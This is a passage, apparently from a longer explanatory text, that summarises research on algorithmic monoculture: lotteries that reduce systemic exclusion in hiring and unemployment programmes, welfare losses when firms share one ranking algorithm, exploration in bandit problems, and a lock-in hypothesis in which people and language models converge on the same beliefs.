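Jain and colleagues measure the benefit by the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. If three employers agree on the ranking and each takes the top quarter, the rate is 75%. If each instead runs the partial lottery above independently, it falls to about 66%. Other combinations lower the rate further. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, the best partial lottery with a 2% loss of accuracy cut the rate by over 20%.

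They also tested lotteries on Swiss data from 2003. The task was to find people who would stay unemployed for at least a year, so they could get help with job search or training. The data covered 78,294 people who had received no help, so the researchers knew what happened to each person without it. There were places for a quarter of them.

Jain and colleagues based one lottery on disagreement between models. They trained 11 versions of a model, each on a random half of the training data. Anyone ranked in the top quarter by all 11 versions got a place. The remaining places went by lottery to people ranked there by only some versions, with better odds for those ranked there by more versions. The table shows the proportion of selected people who actually stayed unemployed for a year, for three common types of model.

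| Type of model | Places filled by lottery | No lottery | Lottery based on disagreement | Lottery of equal size near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

The random forest could fill a third of the places by lottery and lose only 0.2 percentage points, because the lottery was mostly among people the model couldn't reliably tell apart. The lottery resembles Thompson sampling in this respect.

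A third lottery covered people unlike most of those in the training data. It redistributed only 1% to 3% of the places, among a fifth of all the people, with a loss of 0.4 to 0.7 points.

### When every firm uses the same algorithm

Systemic exclusion is one of several objections to algorithmic monoculture, in which all decision-makers in a field use the same algorithm. Monoculture can also lower the quality of decisions, even if the shared algorithm is the most accurate available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this is possible in a model with two firms.

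Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own staff or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The firms then take turns, in random order, hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available on their list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the second name on the same list, so neither firm hires a good candidate whom the algorithm ranks last. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it can correct such a mistake.

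For example, suppose that three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to any firm. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's average hire is worth:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
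|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 2.242 | 2.227 |
| The algorithm | 2.282 | 2.239 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 2.239, slightly less than the 2.242 each would get if neither did.

The loss in this example is tiny. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with a loss of about 4%, and a three-firm example where the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect depends on the kind of ranking error. If each ranking is made by drawing candidates one at a time from a softmax, sharing a ranking makes no difference, because the second name on the shared list is as good on average as a fresh draw from the remaining candidates.

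Raghavan later took a more favourable view of monoculture in the paper with Hedden. They argue that monoculture doesn't leave more people without jobs. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people and each person can take only one, 10 people miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

This doesn't contradict the simulations by Jain and colleagues, in which every decision-maker can select the same person. Several employers can interview the same few people and leave everyone else with no interviews, whereas a person usually takes only one job or mortgage. A lottery can therefore reduce the number of people who never get an interview, but when the number of jobs is fixed, it mainly changes who gets them.

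Hedden and Raghavan also question the fairness argument for lotteries. They note that Broome finds weighted chances plausible but doesn't argue for them, and they suggest that fairness may simply require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, giving everyone some chance isn't always fairer than giving some people none. If two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first outright is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

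On accuracy, they reply that firms could combine their separate assessments into one shared score. In their hiring simulations, this score did best, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. They acknowledge that collecting all the assessments may be impractical. Separate algorithms may also help less in reality than in the simulations, because they often learn from overlapping data and so make similar mistakes.

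### Can separate algorithms replace random exploration?

Hedden and Raghavan think that a lack of exploration is perhaps the most convincing objection to monoculture. They tested this objection with a two-option bandit in which 1,000 users arrive one after another and each chooses greedily. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. In the alternative, users belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, plus a few initial trials shared with everyone.

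With more groups, the combined results identified the better option more often. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that, over a long enough run, separate groups fail less often than a single group.

The earlier example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 shows why. If both options fail their first trial, a single greedy learner settles on the worse one 45% of the time, but five separate learners all settle on it only 2% of the time. Separation doesn't help if the shared trials favour the worse option, because all five learners then start with the same misleading evidence.

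Even a hiring monoculture has to explore some, because the firms can't all hire the same person. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Separate assessments still led to better hires than a single ordinary algorithm. Pooling the firms' initial information led to much better hires than separate assessments did, with about as few mistakes about which candidates were best.

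A group of systems can explore together even if each one is deterministic and none is designed to explore. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept a shared algorithm that explores as much as UCB, but they observe that Google, Netflix and most other large platforms experiment to some degree. They also cite research showing that small amounts of randomness can provide enough exploration. They think randomisation might give a monoculture some of the benefits of variety.

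### Lock-in between people and language models

Language models could leave people with much the same opinions if millions consult the same few models, which then learn from what those people write. Under what Qiu and colleagues call the lock-in hypothesis, this feedback loop will entrench false beliefs. In their formal model, a group converges on a false belief once trust between the users and the AI adviser passes a threshold.

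The cause is double counting. A user treats the adviser's opinion as new evidence, although it partly reflects what the user told it earlier. Above the threshold, confidence grows so fast that users soon give new observations almost no weight, so the continuing randomness in those observations doesn't correct the error. The final error depends mostly on noise in the early observations. As in the urn with squared weights, the result is hard to predict at the start and very stable afterwards.

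Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who could see the group's opinions. After up to 200 rounds of consultation, the group had converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. This may be partly because the instructions told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words.

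For evidence from real users, they analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They arranged concepts from the conversations in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

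Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

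Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. A new version can differ from the old one in many ways, so a change in what users write about doesn't show that the model had learned their opinions and reinforced them.

Another mechanism can easily look like this loop, as an earlier simulation shows. One hundred simulated users asked an AI tutor about statements in a shared list, added what they had learned and could move statements up or down. The list kept only its top 100 statements. In two of the three runs, a single topic eventually took over the list. It was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other.

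When the researchers removed the limit of 100 statements, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded that the limit had probably caused it and replaced the design. The process resembles drift. A topic that dropped off the list was hard to recover because the simulated users had instructions to treat the list as their only source of knowledge. Keeping the old statements prevented the lock-in without making anyone's choices more random.
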